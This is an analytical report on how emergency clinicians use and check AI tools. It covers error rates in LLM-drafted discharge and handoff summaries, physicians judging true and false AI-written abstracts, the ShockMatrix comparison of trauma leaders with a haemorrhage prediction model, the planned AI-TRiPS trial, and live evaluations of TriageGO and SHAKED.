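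One trauma leader will therefore never see enough cases to judge the system from experience. A hospital, or more likely several together, would have to record the advice, the decision and the outcome for every patient, including those whose clinicians rejected the advice. They would then have to compare patients who were similarly ill. These records could also expose the kind of bias that the heat maps did not show, because a list of all patients over 80 would show that the system had predicted pneumonia for every one of them. The team could then learn before the next patient arrives that the system's pneumonia predictions are unreliable for people over 80, a warning short enough to use in an emergency.

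## AI-written summaries: which errors clinicians catch and which they miss

The synthesis in the trauma experiment contained no mistakes, and one participant saw it as fairly objective. But language models do make mistakes when they summarize a patient's record, and a reader who has only the summary may see no sign of them.

### Additions, omissions and emphasis

The injured cyclist from the first section takes a blood thinner and is probably bleeding internally. A summary of the case could mislead the team in several ways.

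| Error | Invented example | How a reader might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | "Head scan normal", though nobody scanned the head | Look for the scan |
| Omission | No mention of the blood thinner | Go back to the paramedic's report |
| Emphasis | The summary opens with a grazed knee and gives the blood pressure last | Read to the end and weigh the facts again |

Researchers often call an addition a *hallucination* or *confabulation*. A reader can see and question an added statement, but nothing on the screen shows where a fact is missing.

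Published error rates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) found hallucinations in 42% and omissions in 47% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 randomly chosen adult emergency visits in San Francisco. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta, 2025) reports much lower rates for summaries of consultations, 1.47% for hallucinations and 3.45% for omissions. Pimenta works for Tortus AI, a company in this field, but most of the gap could arise because Pimenta's rates are per sentence and Williams and colleagues' are per summary. If 1.47% of sentences contain a hallucination and errors occur independently, 42% of 37-sentence summaries will contain at least one.

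GPT-4 is now an old model, so neither rate is a good guide to what current systems produce. The findings on where errors occur may stay relevant for longer. Williams and colleagues found hallucinations mostly in the part of the summary describing the patient's plan, and omissions mostly in the history and physical examination. An invented plan could mislead the next doctor about what treatment the patient has had, and a missing examination finding could hide the reason for that treatment.

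Errors of emphasis are harder to count because nothing in the text is false. The closest measure is probably *curation*, or how well a note selects what matters. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* compares model-written and physician-written notes for handing emergency patients over to another team. Clinicians rated each note from 1 to 5.

| Quality | Model's notes | Physicians' notes | Difference |
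|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.00 | 4.16 | 0.16 |
| Usefulness | 4.04 | 4.36 | 0.32 |
| Correctness | 4.52 | 4.90 | 0.38 |
| Patient safety | 4.06 | 4.50 | 0.44 |
| Curation | 4.24 | 4.76 | 0.52 |
| Readability | 4.00 | 4.64 | 0.64 |

The model's notes came closest to the physicians' notes on completeness and were further behind on curation. Physicians' notes got the top mark for curation in 105 of 150 ratings, and the model's notes got it in 51. The model seems to have included most of the facts but been worse than the physicians at choosing among them. A trauma leader with a few seconds to read may find a complete but badly ordered note little better than an incomplete one.

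### Discharge documents in a children's emergency department

All these figures describe text that no clinician has corrected. Hospitals usually have a doctor review and sign each draft, so the errors that remain after review matter more. A 2026 randomized trial in a paediatric emergency department measured these. Yusuf Yesil, a doctor who writes about medical AI, gives its results in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (2026).

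The researchers randomly assigned 153 children who were being discharged to two groups. In one group, clinicians assembled the discharge documents from standard templates. In the other, an open-weight language model (one whose parameters anyone can download) wrote a draft on the hospital's own computers, and clinicians edited it before signing. The analysis covered 117 children, 59 with template documents and 58 with AI drafts.

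To find the errors that clinicians missed, researchers need the patient's chart, the unedited AI draft and the signed document. They compare the draft with the chart to identify the model's errors, then with the signed document to see which of those errors the clinician corrected. The invented example below follows four statements about one child.

| Chart | AI draft | Signed document | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
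| Nothing about allergies | "No known allergies" | Sentence deleted | Addition removed |
| Nothing about vaccinations | "Vaccinations up to date" | "Vaccinations up to date" | Addition missed |
| "BS normal", meaning breath sounds | "Blood sugar normal" | "Blood sugar normal" | Wrong expansion missed |
| Fever for two days | "Fever for two days" | "Two-day history of fever" | Change of style only |

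In the trial, clinicians removed 18 of the model's 22 unsupported additions (82%) but corrected only 6 of its 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations (27%). The 95% intervals are about 61% to 93% and 13% to 48%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But these intervals treat each error as independent. If the model wrongly expanded the same abbreviation repeatedly, or a few hurried doctors signed most of the faulty documents, the intervals should be wider.

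One likely reason for the difference is that the doctor had just treated the child and would remember that nobody took an X-ray. A wrong expansion replaces something that really was in the chart, so the doctor sees a normal-looking statement where they expect one. Whoever wrote "BS" also knows what it meant and may read that meaning into the line. The trial did not test these explanations.

Most physicians also caught a false addition in a smaller Korean study, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*. Researchers checked 50 drafts of emergency discharge notes and found one that included invented treatment, a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the six physicians who edited that draft removed the error. The one who missed it was the least experienced, but one person's lapse is very weak evidence that experience matters.

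The Korean researchers also found six omissions. To judge how much they mattered, the researchers checked the notes that the six physicians had written by hand for the same patients. Of these 36 notes, 21 (58%) left out the same item, which the researchers took as a sign that the missing items were not critical for safety. This is plausible, but busy doctors also forget important things, and 15 of the notes did include the item. The comparison better shows that handwritten notes have gaps too, so an AI draft can be an improvement without being perfect. It does not show whether a physician who edits a draft will put a missing fact back.

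### What the families understood

The paediatric trial mainly tested whether families understood the discharge information better. At follow-up, the researchers measured how closely each family's understanding matched the child's record. The difference between the groups was −0.01 (interval −0.12 to 0.10). If the scale runs from 0 to 1, a large benefit is unlikely, but a gain or loss of about ten percentage points is still possible. Families also hear the doctor explain the diagnosis in person, which may affect their understanding more than the document does.

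The analysis is missing 36 children, almost a quarter of those randomized. This adds some uncertainty, because the families who are hardest to reach after a visit may also have understood the least.

The missed errors would hardly change an average of this kind. Suppose each of the 16 uncorrected abbreviations reached a different family and caused it to misunderstand one of ten facts. Average understanding in the AI group would fall by about 0.03 (0.1 × 16/58), which is well within the interval, even if one of those families misunderstood the most important fact.

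None of the 117 final records for physicians contained a discrepancy that reviewers rated as seriously consequential. This suggests that such discrepancies are not typical, but only 58 of the records began as AI drafts. With no events in *n* cases, the true rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n*, or about 5% here. A busy department that discharges 20,000 children a year would need a much tighter limit. The researchers also did not follow the children's long-term health, so the ratings reflect how dangerous each discrepancy appeared to reviewers.

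### Edits as a measure of safety

Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts (83%), but 20 of the 44 errors in the two categories survived (16 wrong expansions and 4 additions). That is about one surviving error for every three documents, so a high editing rate does not prove that clinicians review the drafts carefully.

In the invented example above, the edit count would be two. One edit removed an error and the other only rephrased a correct statement, while two errors stayed in. Counting edits doesn't involve checking the draft against the chart, so the count cannot distinguish corrections from rewording or show which errors remain. A low count is also hard to interpret, because a doctor who changes nothing may have received a perfect draft or may not have read it.

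The same ambiguity affects measures of how much AI text doctors keep. In *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption*, Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues (2026) traced text from a model's drafts into the final discharge letters of a Dutch academic hospital. Retained text shows that doctors found the drafts usable, which is useful to know before a hospital spends more on a system, but not that the text was correct. If doctors become less careful as they get used to the drafts, the measure will improve while safety declines.

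Yesil recommends that hospitals compare unedited drafts with the final records to find persistent errors. The comparison also has to include the chart, because without it a false statement that appears in both versions can't be distinguished from a true one. Checking every document against the chart would take up the time the drafts save, so a hospital would probably check a random sample.

Wrongly expanded abbreviations should be easier to prevent than most errors. They can occur only where the chart contains an abbreviation, so software could underline each expansion and show the original letters beside it, or leave ambiguous abbreviations unexpanded. A doctor would then check a few marked words instead of the whole page. The trial did not test these features, and marking one type of possible error might make doctors less alert to others, as the hidden predictions in the Michigan experiment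 may have done.

To measure what review contributes, researchers need to compare AI drafts that clinicians edited with unedited drafts and with documents clinicians wrote alone. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* describes a pilot trial in ophthalmology with this design. Seventeen physicians at Kyoto University Hospital wrote discharge summaries and referrals for six simulated patients. Those who edited AI drafts finished each summary about 59 seconds sooner, but the interval around that estimate runs from 151 seconds faster to 32 seconds slower, and their referrals took longer. If careful review uses up most of the time that AI drafting saves, clinicians in a busy department will be tempted to review less carefully.

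### True and false research abstracts

Doctors can check a discharge draft against what they know of the patient, but they often have nothing at hand to compare with a language model's summary of medical research. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes an experiment with 20 physicians in emergency medicine and trauma surgery at four German hospitals. Each read four research abstracts written by GPT-5. Half contained accurate claims, and half contained deliberately false claims with plausible explanations to support them. The physicians rated each abstract and said whether they would act on it.

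| | Would act | Would not act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True abstract** | 31 | 9 | 40 |
| **False abstract** | 23 | 17 | 40 |

The physicians would have acted on 78% of the true abstracts and 58% of the false ones. Yesil describes these rates as almost the same, which somewhat understates a gap of 20 percentage points. But with 40 ratings of each kind of abstract, the confidence interval for the gap runs from about zero to 40 points, so the physicians may have had no ability to tell true abstracts from false ones, or a fairly useful one.

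Another way to read the table is to treat a physician's willingness to act as a test for whether an abstract is true. The *likelihood ratio* shows how much a positive result should change the odds:

likelihood ratio = (31/40) / (23/40) = 1.35

Half the abstracts were true. A physician's decision to act on an abstract raised the chance that it was true from 50% to 57% (likelihood ratio 1.35). In practice, far fewer than half of AI-written abstracts would be false. If 90% were true, the decision would add very little information, raising that chance from 90% to 92%. The interval around the ratio, 0.98 to 1.85, includes 1, at which the decision would add no information.

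The physicians' ratings were no better at separating the true abstracts from the false ones. The mean accuracy score was 3.15 for true abstracts and 2.88 for false ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and scores for structure and grammar were nearly identical. Physicians gave higher scores for accuracy, precision and structure to the abstracts they would act on. Yesil concludes that persuasive writing drove their decisions, but the ratings can't establish this, because a physician who already believes a claim is likely both to act on it and to rate the abstract as accurate and well structured. Grammar scores did not differ between the abstracts physicians would and would not act on, which counts against the idea that polished writing alone persuaded them.

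The physicians also probably could not have done much better, because an abstract reports a result without the data behind it, and a false result with a sensible explanation looks just like a true one. The same physicians might have accepted as many false claims from a human author, since the experiment included no human-written abstracts for comparison.

The 80 ratings came from only 20 people, and if everyone read the same four abstracts, the whole result rests on two true abstracts and two false ones. A single false claim that happened to match current practice could account for many of the 23 errors. Survey respondents also face no consequences for saying they would act on a claim. Before changing a treatment, a doctor would normally look up the guideline, read the full paper or ask a colleague. Doctors under pressure might skip those steps, but they are unlikely to be reading research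 abstracts during a resuscitation. The experiment is better evidence of how well physicians can judge unfamiliar claims from the text alone than of how often they would mistreat a patient.

### Ratings of summaries and decisions about patients

Many studies ask clinicians to rate summaries, and their results conflict. In Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries*, doctors who did not know who had written each summary approved 92% of the AI summaries and 70% of the clinicians' with minor changes. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, from a Dutch academic hospital, was less favourable to the AI. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of 292 physicians' letters and 85.3% of the AI letters for the same cases, and both rejected nine of the AI letters and none of the physicians'. Yet the AI letters scored at least as high as the physicians'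 for correctness in 98.3% of cases, so the reviewers evidently had doubts that the correctness score did not reflect. Neither study was specifically about emergency care.

Reviewers can also miss the same errors as the doctors who sign the drafts. A reviewer who reads "blood sugar normal" in a fluent letter has no reason to lower the correctness score unless they check the chart and recognize what "BS" meant there.

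A rating can also miss problems with timing. *Pediatric nurses put AI-generated surgical handoffs to the test* (Hagland, 2026) reports that nurses who reviewed 117 summaries of children's operations found that AI could make surgeons' notes clearer, but questions remained about accuracy and timeliness. A delay of a few minutes may be harmless on a surgical ward, but for the cyclist, a summary that was accurate at the fourth minute would still show a systolic pressure of 98 at the eighth, when the true figure was 86.

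Williams and colleagues, the Korean researchers and the raters of the handoff notes all judged documents, and none measured whether a summary changed a decision to treat or admit a patient. *Physician- versus Large Language Model-Generated Clinical Summaries in the Emergency Department* compares "one-liners" written by physicians and by a model for 99 emergency visits. Clinicians use these short statements of history and symptoms to decide quickly, so the comparison is closer to the point of decision, although a better one-liner does not necessarily lead to a better decision.

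Suppose, with invented numbers, that clinicians make the right admission decision for 70% of patients when they search the chart themselves, 75% with a sound summary and 50% with a summary that contains an error relevant to the decision. Using the formula from the first section, the break-even is (0.70 − 0.50) / (0.75 − 0.50) = 0.80, so the summary improves decisions only if more than 80% of summaries are free of such errors. Many hallucinations and omissions would not affect the decision, so we cannot tell from the 42% and 47% that Williams and colleagues found whether GPT-4 exceeded that threshold. If a sound summary helps as little as the synthesis seemed to help in the trauma experiment, the break-even is close to 1, and time saved would be the main argument for using summaries.

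Clinicians could catch fewer errors in AI summaries in an emergency than the paediatric trial suggests. The trial's clinicians knew the children and reviewed the draft at the end of the visit, so they were well placed to notice an invented finding. A doctor who reads a chart summary at the start of a visit has not yet examined the patient and can't remember what happened at the previous visit. In that position, doctors might miss additions as easily as the trial's clinicians missed wrong abbreviations, even though those clinicians caught most additions.

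An experiment could measure which errors emergency clinicians catch by giving them the same charts with no summary, a correct summary, or a summary with a planted error, and asking whom they would admit and how they would treat each patient. The planted errors should include omissions as well as additions, because a clinician has to open the chart to discover that the summary left out a blood thinner. Recording whether clinicians open the chart, and how long they take, would show whether a summary saves time by helping them read the chart faster or because they skip it.

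## Clinicians and a prediction model compared on bleeding trauma patients

Advice can improve a decision only if it is sometimes right when the clinician would have been wrong. Researchers can check for this before any clinician sees the advice by running a *silent comparison*. A clinician and a model each make a prediction about the same real patient, and the researchers score both when they know the outcome. The model's prediction stays hidden, so a bad model can't mislead anyone. Researchers in ShockMatrix, a French project on severe bleeding after injury, have made this comparison twice.

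### The pilot

Gauss, Moyer, Colas and colleagues (2024), in *Pilot deployment of a machine-learning enhanced prediction of need for hemorrhage resuscitation*, built a model from the records of 28,614 injured adults, 11% of whom needed treatment for severe bleeding. It uses nine facts that a hospital can learn before the patient arrives: whether the injury is blunt or penetrating, the lowest systolic and diastolic blood pressures, the highest heart rate, the haemoglobin level in capillary blood, the volume of fluid given, whether the patient has a breathing tube, whether the patient is receiving drugs that support blood pressure, and whether the pelvis is obviously injured. Many earlier models needed scans or hospital tests, whose results come too late to help the team prepare.

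French ambulance services usually alert the hospital 10 to 60 minutes before they arrive. In the pilot, the trauma leader used this time to enter the nine facts into a smartphone app, marking any that were unknown. The leader then predicted whether the patient would need treatment for bleeding and rated their confidence in that prediction from 0 to 100. The app did not show the model's prediction, partly for legal and regulatory reasons and partly because the researchers thought it was too early to give clinicians untested advice.

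The researchers later looked up what had happened. A patient counted as having needed treatment if any one of these was true:

- the team transfused red blood cells in the resuscitation room
- the patient received at least four units of red cells within six hours
- the patient had surgery or another procedure to stop bleeding within six hours
- the patient died of bleeding within 24 hours

Of the 139 patients in the pilot, 22 met this definition. Clinicians had predicted 14 of them and the model 11, so *sensitivity*, the share of patients in need who were identified, was 64% for clinicians and 50% for the model. *Specificity*, the share of the other patients correctly left out, was 79% for clinicians and 85% for the model, or about 24 false alarms from clinicians and 17 from the model.

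Gauss and colleagues call the two performances comparable, but a difference of three patients in 22 doesn't rule out a clear advantage for either side. They also suspect that the clinicians may have predicted better than usual because they knew about the comparison and wanted to do well. Penetrating injuries, such as stab wounds, were about twice as common in the pilot as in the records used to build the model, and the researchers retrained the model before the larger study.

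### Two predictions for each of 1,292 patients

The larger study ran in eight French trauma centres from August 2022 to June 2024. Tobias Gauss and Julie Josse, who co-wrote the study, discuss it in BIDMC's *Comparison of machine learning and human prediction to identify trauma patients* (2026). Trauma leaders again entered nine facts and made their own prediction without seeing the model's. Need was defined almost the same way, except that the six-hour threshold was now more than four units. The registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Prospective Validation of the SHOCKMATRIX Hemorrhage Predictive Model*, excluded patients whose scans had already shown active bleeding, since there would have been nothing left to predict.

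Of the 1,292 patients, 170 (13%) needed treatment. The researchers published likelihood ratios for a "yes" (LR+) and a "no" (LR−). Sensitivity and specificity follow from these two ratios:

specificity = (LR+ − 1) / (LR+ − LR−)

sensitivity = LR+ × (1 − specificity)

| | LR+ | LR− | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 3.74 | 0.36 | 71% | 81% |
| Model | 4.01 | 0.35 | 71% | 82% |
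| Both used together | – | – | 83% | 73% |

The researchers published the figures in the last row directly, with intervals of 77% to 88% for sensitivity and 70% to 75% for specificity. Since sensitivity rose and specificity fell, "used together" must mean counting a patient as positive if either the clinician's or the model's prediction is positive.

These figures also show how far the errors overlapped. Among patients who needed treatment, clinicians identified 71%, the model identified 71%, and at least one of them identified 83%, so both identified the same 59% (71 + 71 − 83). The same calculation gives the overlap in false alarms. The results per 100 patients are as follows.

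| Who predicted a need | Patients who needed treatment | Patients who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 7.8 | 8.4 |
| Clinician only | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| Model only | 1.6 | 7.0 |
| Neither | 2.2 | 63.4 |
| Total | 13.2 | 86.8 |

Calculating Cohen's kappa from these numbers gives 0.52, close to the published 0.51. Kappa measures agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement.

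Clinicians and the model therefore made partly *complementary errors*, meaning that each caught some patients whom the other missed. But while each missed 29% of the patients in need, they both missed the same 17%, compared with about 8% if their errors had been independent. This overlap is unsurprising because they used much the same information, and both can miss a patient who is bleeding internally but still has a normal pulse and blood pressure.

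### More patients caught, more false alarms

Clinicians alone caught 9.4 of the 13.2 patients who needed treatment and raised 16.4 false alarms. Adding the model's alarms to theirs would have caught another 1.6 patients and produced another 7.0 false alarms, or between four and five false alarms for each additional patient caught.

Whether that is a good trade depends on what the hospital does with an alarm. If it only brings blood to the room and calls in a surgeon, a false alarm takes some staff time. In the pilot, the researchers set the model to flag patients whose estimated risk was above 11%, which suggests they considered a missed patient roughly eight times as bad as a false alarm (0.89 / 0.11). By that standard, the combination is worthwhile. It would not be if each alarm led to an immediate transfusion and doctors considered a missed patient only three times as bad as an unnecessary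 transfusion.

The rise in sensitivity is less impressive than it looks, because adding a second source of alarms can never reduce the number of patients caught. Even random alarms would catch a few more, with about 18 false alarms for each extra patient. The model did much better than that, but a fairer comparison is with clinicians who use a lower threshold for predicting that a patient needs treatment. A rough calculation suggests that, with as many false alarms as the combination, clinicians alone would have caught about 79% of the patients in need, compared with 83% for the combination. This assumes that the strength of their suspicion follows bell curves of equal width in patients who do and do not need treatment. The published interval for the combination includes 79%, so telling trauma leaders to call for blood sooner might achieve much of the benefit without a model.

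### Whether the outcome was a fair test

Three of the four signs of need are treatments that clinicians chose to give, so a clinician's prediction can make the predicted treatment more likely. A leader who expects heavy bleeding has blood waiting by the bed and may give a unit that a colleague would have withheld, and the prediction then counts as correct. The pediatric trauma experiment avoided this problem in its borderline transfusion cases by asking experts whether each child had needed blood.

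The ShockMatrix model has a related problem, because it learned from records of the same kind of decision. Tandle, Wohlgemut and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the clinical relevance of haemorrhage prediction models in trauma*, criticize bleeding models that learn from earlier clinicians' choices. In AABB's *AI Model May Help Identify Trauma Patients Requiring Prehospital Transfusion* (2026), the developers of a newer, multinational model similarly note that the transfusions recorded in their data reflect clinical judgment and local practice. The ShockMatrix model may therefore partly predict what French trauma teams usually do. The bias probably still favours the clinicians in this comparison, since only they could influence how the patient was treated.

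Good treatment can also make a correct prediction look wrong. *Predicting the need for massive transfusion*, a study at a US trauma centre, reports 26 cases in which surgeons called for a large supply of blood and an app also rated the need as moderate or high. Four of those patients received fewer than ten units because surgeons had stopped the bleeding early. If researchers defined need as ten units or more, they would count these four predictions as false alarms.

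Another concern is that the French researchers analysed only 1,292 of 5,550 potentially eligible patients (23%). Trauma leaders may have skipped the app when several casualties arrived together or when the ambulance was only minutes away, and nobody knows how well clinicians or the model would have predicted in those cases. The included patients needed treatment about as often as those in the earlier records (13% versus 11%), which is mildly reassuring.

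### From complementary errors to better decisions

The combined result comes from a rule that the researchers applied afterwards, and clinicians who see the model's prediction may not follow it. To match that result, they would have to accept the model's prediction whenever it predicted a need for treatment that they had not expected, and ignore it whenever it predicted no need where they had expected one. For every 100 patients, the model would predict a need for treatment in 8.6 whom the clinician had not expected to need it, and only 1.6 of those would need it. It would predict no need in 9.6 whom the clinician had expected to need treatment, and 1.6 of those would need it.

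Suppose instead that clinicians switch to the model's prediction in half of the cases where it disagrees with them, in each direction. They catch 0.8 more patients in need but miss 0.8 whom they would otherwise have caught, so sensitivity stays the same. They add 3.5 false alarms and avoid 4.0, a net fall of 0.5. The formula from the pediatric trauma experiment, gain = *f* × (*a* − *u*), also gives a small gain. The clinicians' overall accuracy was about 80% and the model's about 81%, so even clinicians who always followed the model would gain only about one percentage point.

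Trauma leaders could do better if they could tell which contradicting predictions were right, but a silent comparison can't show whether they can. They may have information the model lacks, such as how worried the paramedic sounded. They may also dismiss a correct prediction for the same reason they missed the bleeding. In the pediatric trauma experiment, participants changed 18% of the answers that the advice contradicted. If trauma leaders accepted 18% of the unexpected "yes" predictions and ignored every unexpected "no", they would catch about three more patients per 1,000 and raise about 13 more false alarms. The full combination would catch 16 more patients per 1,000 than trauma leaders alone.

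Showing the prediction could also change the clinician's own judgement. In the silent study, trauma leaders had no advice, so they had to think for themselves. If they grow used to seeing a low predicted risk, they may question the ambulance crew less closely and start to miss the same patients as the model. Predictions seem to have had a similar effect on the nurses and nursing students in the Ohio study.

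A silent comparison is still useful because it can rule out a model. If the French model had flagged no patients whom the clinicians missed, its alarms could not have helped anyone, however well the screen was designed. To find out how clinicians respond to the advice, researchers have to show it to them. For 321 patients, the US app recorded the surgeon's first opinion on whether to request a large supply of blood, showed its prediction, and then recorded the final decision. Surgeons did not request the blood for 27 patients whose need the app rated as moderate or high. Gauss and colleagues planned a larger test, a randomized trial of three prediction models in 16 French dispatch centres.

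### A London trial that shows clinicians the predictions

In Marsden's doctoral thesis at Queen Mary University of London, clinicians deciding whether to call for a large supply of blood had a sensitivity of 86%. A Bayesian network had a sensitivity of 96% at the same specificity, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). A later version of the model, designed for use before hospital, predicted *trauma-induced coagulopathy*, a failure of the blood to clot properly after injury. It was not significantly better or worse than expert clinicians at separating high-risk from low-risk patients. *Early clinical evaluation of a machine-learning system for risk prediction* (BMJ Future Health, 2025) concludes that such systems may augment clinicians' predictions.

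The next study, AI-TRiPS, is designed to test this with predictions that clinicians can see. Queen Mary University of London announced a £1.8 million contract for it, and Syfrah (2026) reproduces its registration, NCT07634185. The trial is planned for 1,200 participants at London's four major trauma centres. It has a *stepped-wedge* design, in which all four centres begin with standard care, without seeing the predictions, and switch to the AI display at different times in a random order. After the switch, a dashboard shows the hospital team data from the air ambulance and the patient's predicted risks before the patient arrives.

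Immediately after the initial resuscitation, senior clinicians make their own estimates of the percentage chance that the patient will die, develop coagulopathy or suffer acute kidney injury, and of how many units of red cells the patient will need in the first 24 hours. They also rate their confidence and the mental effort involved.

The trial's registration gives a start date of 1 June 2026, but still listed the trial as "not yet recruiting" when it was last updated on 8 June. DataLookout's *Clinical Evaluation of an AI Risk Prediction System (AI-TRiPS)* lists the same status, so it is unclear whether the trial has enrolled anyone. The researchers expect to finish collecting the main data in June 2027 and to complete the study that December.

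They will score the probabilities mainly with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a clinician gives a 40% chance of coagulopathy to a patient who develops it, the estimate scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. An estimate of 70% would score 0.09.

The trial could show whether clinicians judge real patients' risks more accurately after seeing the predictions, which a silent comparison cannot do. It could also show whether the display encourages misplaced trust by raising clinicians' confidence without improving their accuracy.

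Better estimates would not necessarily mean better treatment. The dashboard shows predicted risks for the same outcomes that clinicians have to estimate, so a clinician's score could improve from 0.36 to 0.09 just by remembering the 70% on the screen. Clinicians also give their estimates after making many of the urgent decisions. The researchers will record decisions, patient outcomes and safety as secondary measures, but 1,200 participants are probably too few to detect a modest change in deaths.

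The design has other weaknesses. Every centre moves from standard care to the display, so clinicians' estimates might improve over the year just from practice. The staggered switches help analysts separate the two effects, but having only four centres limits how well they can do this. Clinicians also estimate each risk only once per patient, so the trial can't directly show who abandoned a correct judgement after seeing a wrong prediction. If the researchers also ran the model before each switch without showing clinicians its predictions, they could identify the patients it got wrong in both periods and check whether clinicians judged those patients less accurately once they could see the predictions.

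It is also not quite clear what advice the trial will test. The University of Aberdeen, a partner in the study, says AI-TRiPS gives both predictions and guidance on managing patients, but the registration lists only the predicted risks of death, coagulopathy, transfusion and kidney injury. If the dashboard shows only those risks, the trial will reveal little about how clinicians respond when an AI system recommends a transfusion.

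## Live evaluations in triage, emergency departments and ambulance dispatch

AI-TRiPS has not yet reported results, but other researchers have given AI advice to staff caring for real patients. Staff can leave the advice unopened or ignore it, so it matters first how often they use it. The evaluations in this section measured how urgently nurses rated patients, how long patients stayed, and how well dispatchers judged emergency calls, but they did not score treatment decisions.

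### A suggested urgency level for triage nurses

A triage nurse at a US emergency department gives each new patient an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). Doctors see patients at levels 1 and 2 first. Patients at levels 4 and 5 often go to a fast track, where staff can treat them without a bed, and those at level 3 typically wait longer.

Taylor and colleagues studied TriageGO, an AI system that suggests a triage level, in three emergency departments of one health system. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026), an economic analysis of the same visits, describes how TriageGO works. The system uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, current medical problems and means of arrival to estimate three probabilities: that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, that the patient will need emergency surgery, and that the hospital will admit the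 patient. If either of the first two is high enough, the system suggests level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it suggests level 3, 4 or 5 based on the probability of admission.

The suggestion appears within seconds in the software the nurse is already using, with a short explanation below it. The explanation is based on *Shapley values*, which estimate how much each fact about the patient contributed to the prediction. In an invented example, the screen suggests level 4 for a 30-year-old with a cough because the oxygen level is normal and the patient has no other illnesses. This AI recommendation concerns urgency rather than treatment, and the nurse can choose another level.

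The analysis compares the 180 days before each department started using the system with the 180 days after. The published counts cover levels 3 to 5, and the first row of the table is the total minus those counts.

| Level the nurse chose | Visits before | Visits after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) | −48 |
| 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) | −4,478 |
| 4–5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) | +12,366 |
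| All | 83,404 | 91,244 | +7,840 |

Nurses put many more patients in the two least urgent triage levels, which made those patients eligible for the fast track. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and the researchers attribute 15.6 minutes of that reduction to the AI system after adjusting for other differences. The share of patients who left before staff had decided whether to admit or discharge them hardly changed (2.3% before and 2.2% after), although long waits are a common reason for leaving.

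The counts do not show how often nurses followed a suggestion. If all 7,840 additional visits were for minor problems, any change in the nurses' choices moved a net total of about 4,500 patients (5% of visits) to a lower level. If the additional patients were as sick as the earlier ones, the net total was about 10,500 (11%). Even a high rate of agreement would not show how much the suggestions influenced nurses, because some would have chosen the same level anyway.

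If the mix of patients stayed the same, the top row means that nurses gave a less urgent level to about 2,200 patients whom they would previously have put at level 1 or 2. This saves time if those patients could safely wait, but it is dangerous if some of them needed intensive care. Researchers check this by counting how many of the patients who later died or went to intensive care were first assigned level 1 or 2. Data on money and patient flow don't show this, because a department can move patients through faster while missing more of the sickest ones.

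### What a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out

Other changes around the time the system arrived, such as the change of season, could also have shortened stays. The three departments started using the system at different times between 19 May 2021 and 4 April 2023. If the first and last departments started on those dates, both had most of their "before" period in winter and most of their "after" period in summer. Winter brings more flu and other chest infections, so the earlier patients may have been sicker. For a department that started in May 2021, the "before" period also included a winter of the COVID-19 pandemic.

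An existing trend can produce the same result. The midpoints of the two periods are about six months apart. If stays were already getting shorter by 2.6 minutes a month, for instance because a department was hiring, they would have become 15.6 minutes shorter without any AI. A new system may also come with training and extra attention from managers, which could improve triage by themselves.

The staggered start helps a little because a single event, such as a new hospital opening nearby, is unlikely to coincide with all three dates. Statistical adjustment also helps, but only for differences the researchers measured. A stronger design would add similar departments without the system, or choose the starting dates at random, as AI-TRiPS plans to do.

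*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* attributes the 9.6% rise in visits to capacity created by shorter stays. But if every patient's stay were 5% shorter, a full department would have room for only about 5.3% more patients. This calculation is rough because it uses medians, but it suggests that almost half of the extra visits had another cause, such as rising demand after the pandemic.

Revenue rose by $15.4 million as visits increased. The hospitals' estimated margin rose by $12.6 million if most of their costs are fixed, or by $0.9 million if each visit costs the same. A hospital that believes the $12.6 million estimate has a strong reason to buy such a system even if its nurses' triage becomes no more accurate. The paper's first listed affiliation is Danaher Diagnostics, a commercial company.

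### SHAKED: good advice that doctors stopped opening

SHAKED is a decision-support system built from several language models. Researchers tested it for four weeks in the emergency department of a large specialist hospital. The study followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one with access to the system and one without. The researchers published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, and *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes them.

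The design closely matches a study registered by Rambam Health Care Campus (2025), a hospital in Haifa, Israel. If the two are the same study, the system reads the patient's electronic record and recommends diagnoses and treatments in real time, before the doctor makes the final decision with a senior colleague. The registration describes an observational study of two wings of the department, so patients were not randomly assigned to doctors with AI support.

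| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Sampled outputs that expert reviewers judged appropriate | 99 of 100 |
| Adverse events detected | 0 |
| Use of the system over the study | Fell from 68% to 30% |
| Odds of opening it, for each further hour of a shift | 28% lower (17% to 38% lower) |
| Odds of opening it for radiology consultations | 2.98 times as high (1.58 to 5.63) |
| Length of stay | 4.9 hours in both units |
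| Consultation cycle time | 9.4 minutes shorter with AI (p = 0.077) |

The hourly effect builds up quickly. Suppose a doctor has a 60% chance of opening the system for a patient at the start of a shift. If the odds fall by 28% every hour, the chance is 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue. Fatigue could explain the fall within a shift, but it does not easily explain the fall over four weeks, because doctors start each shift more rested than they ended the last one. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have found that they seldom learned anything new from the system. The fall within a shift could also have other causes. Later in a shift, a doctor is usually responsible for more patients at once and may spend more time following up earlier decisions than making new ones.

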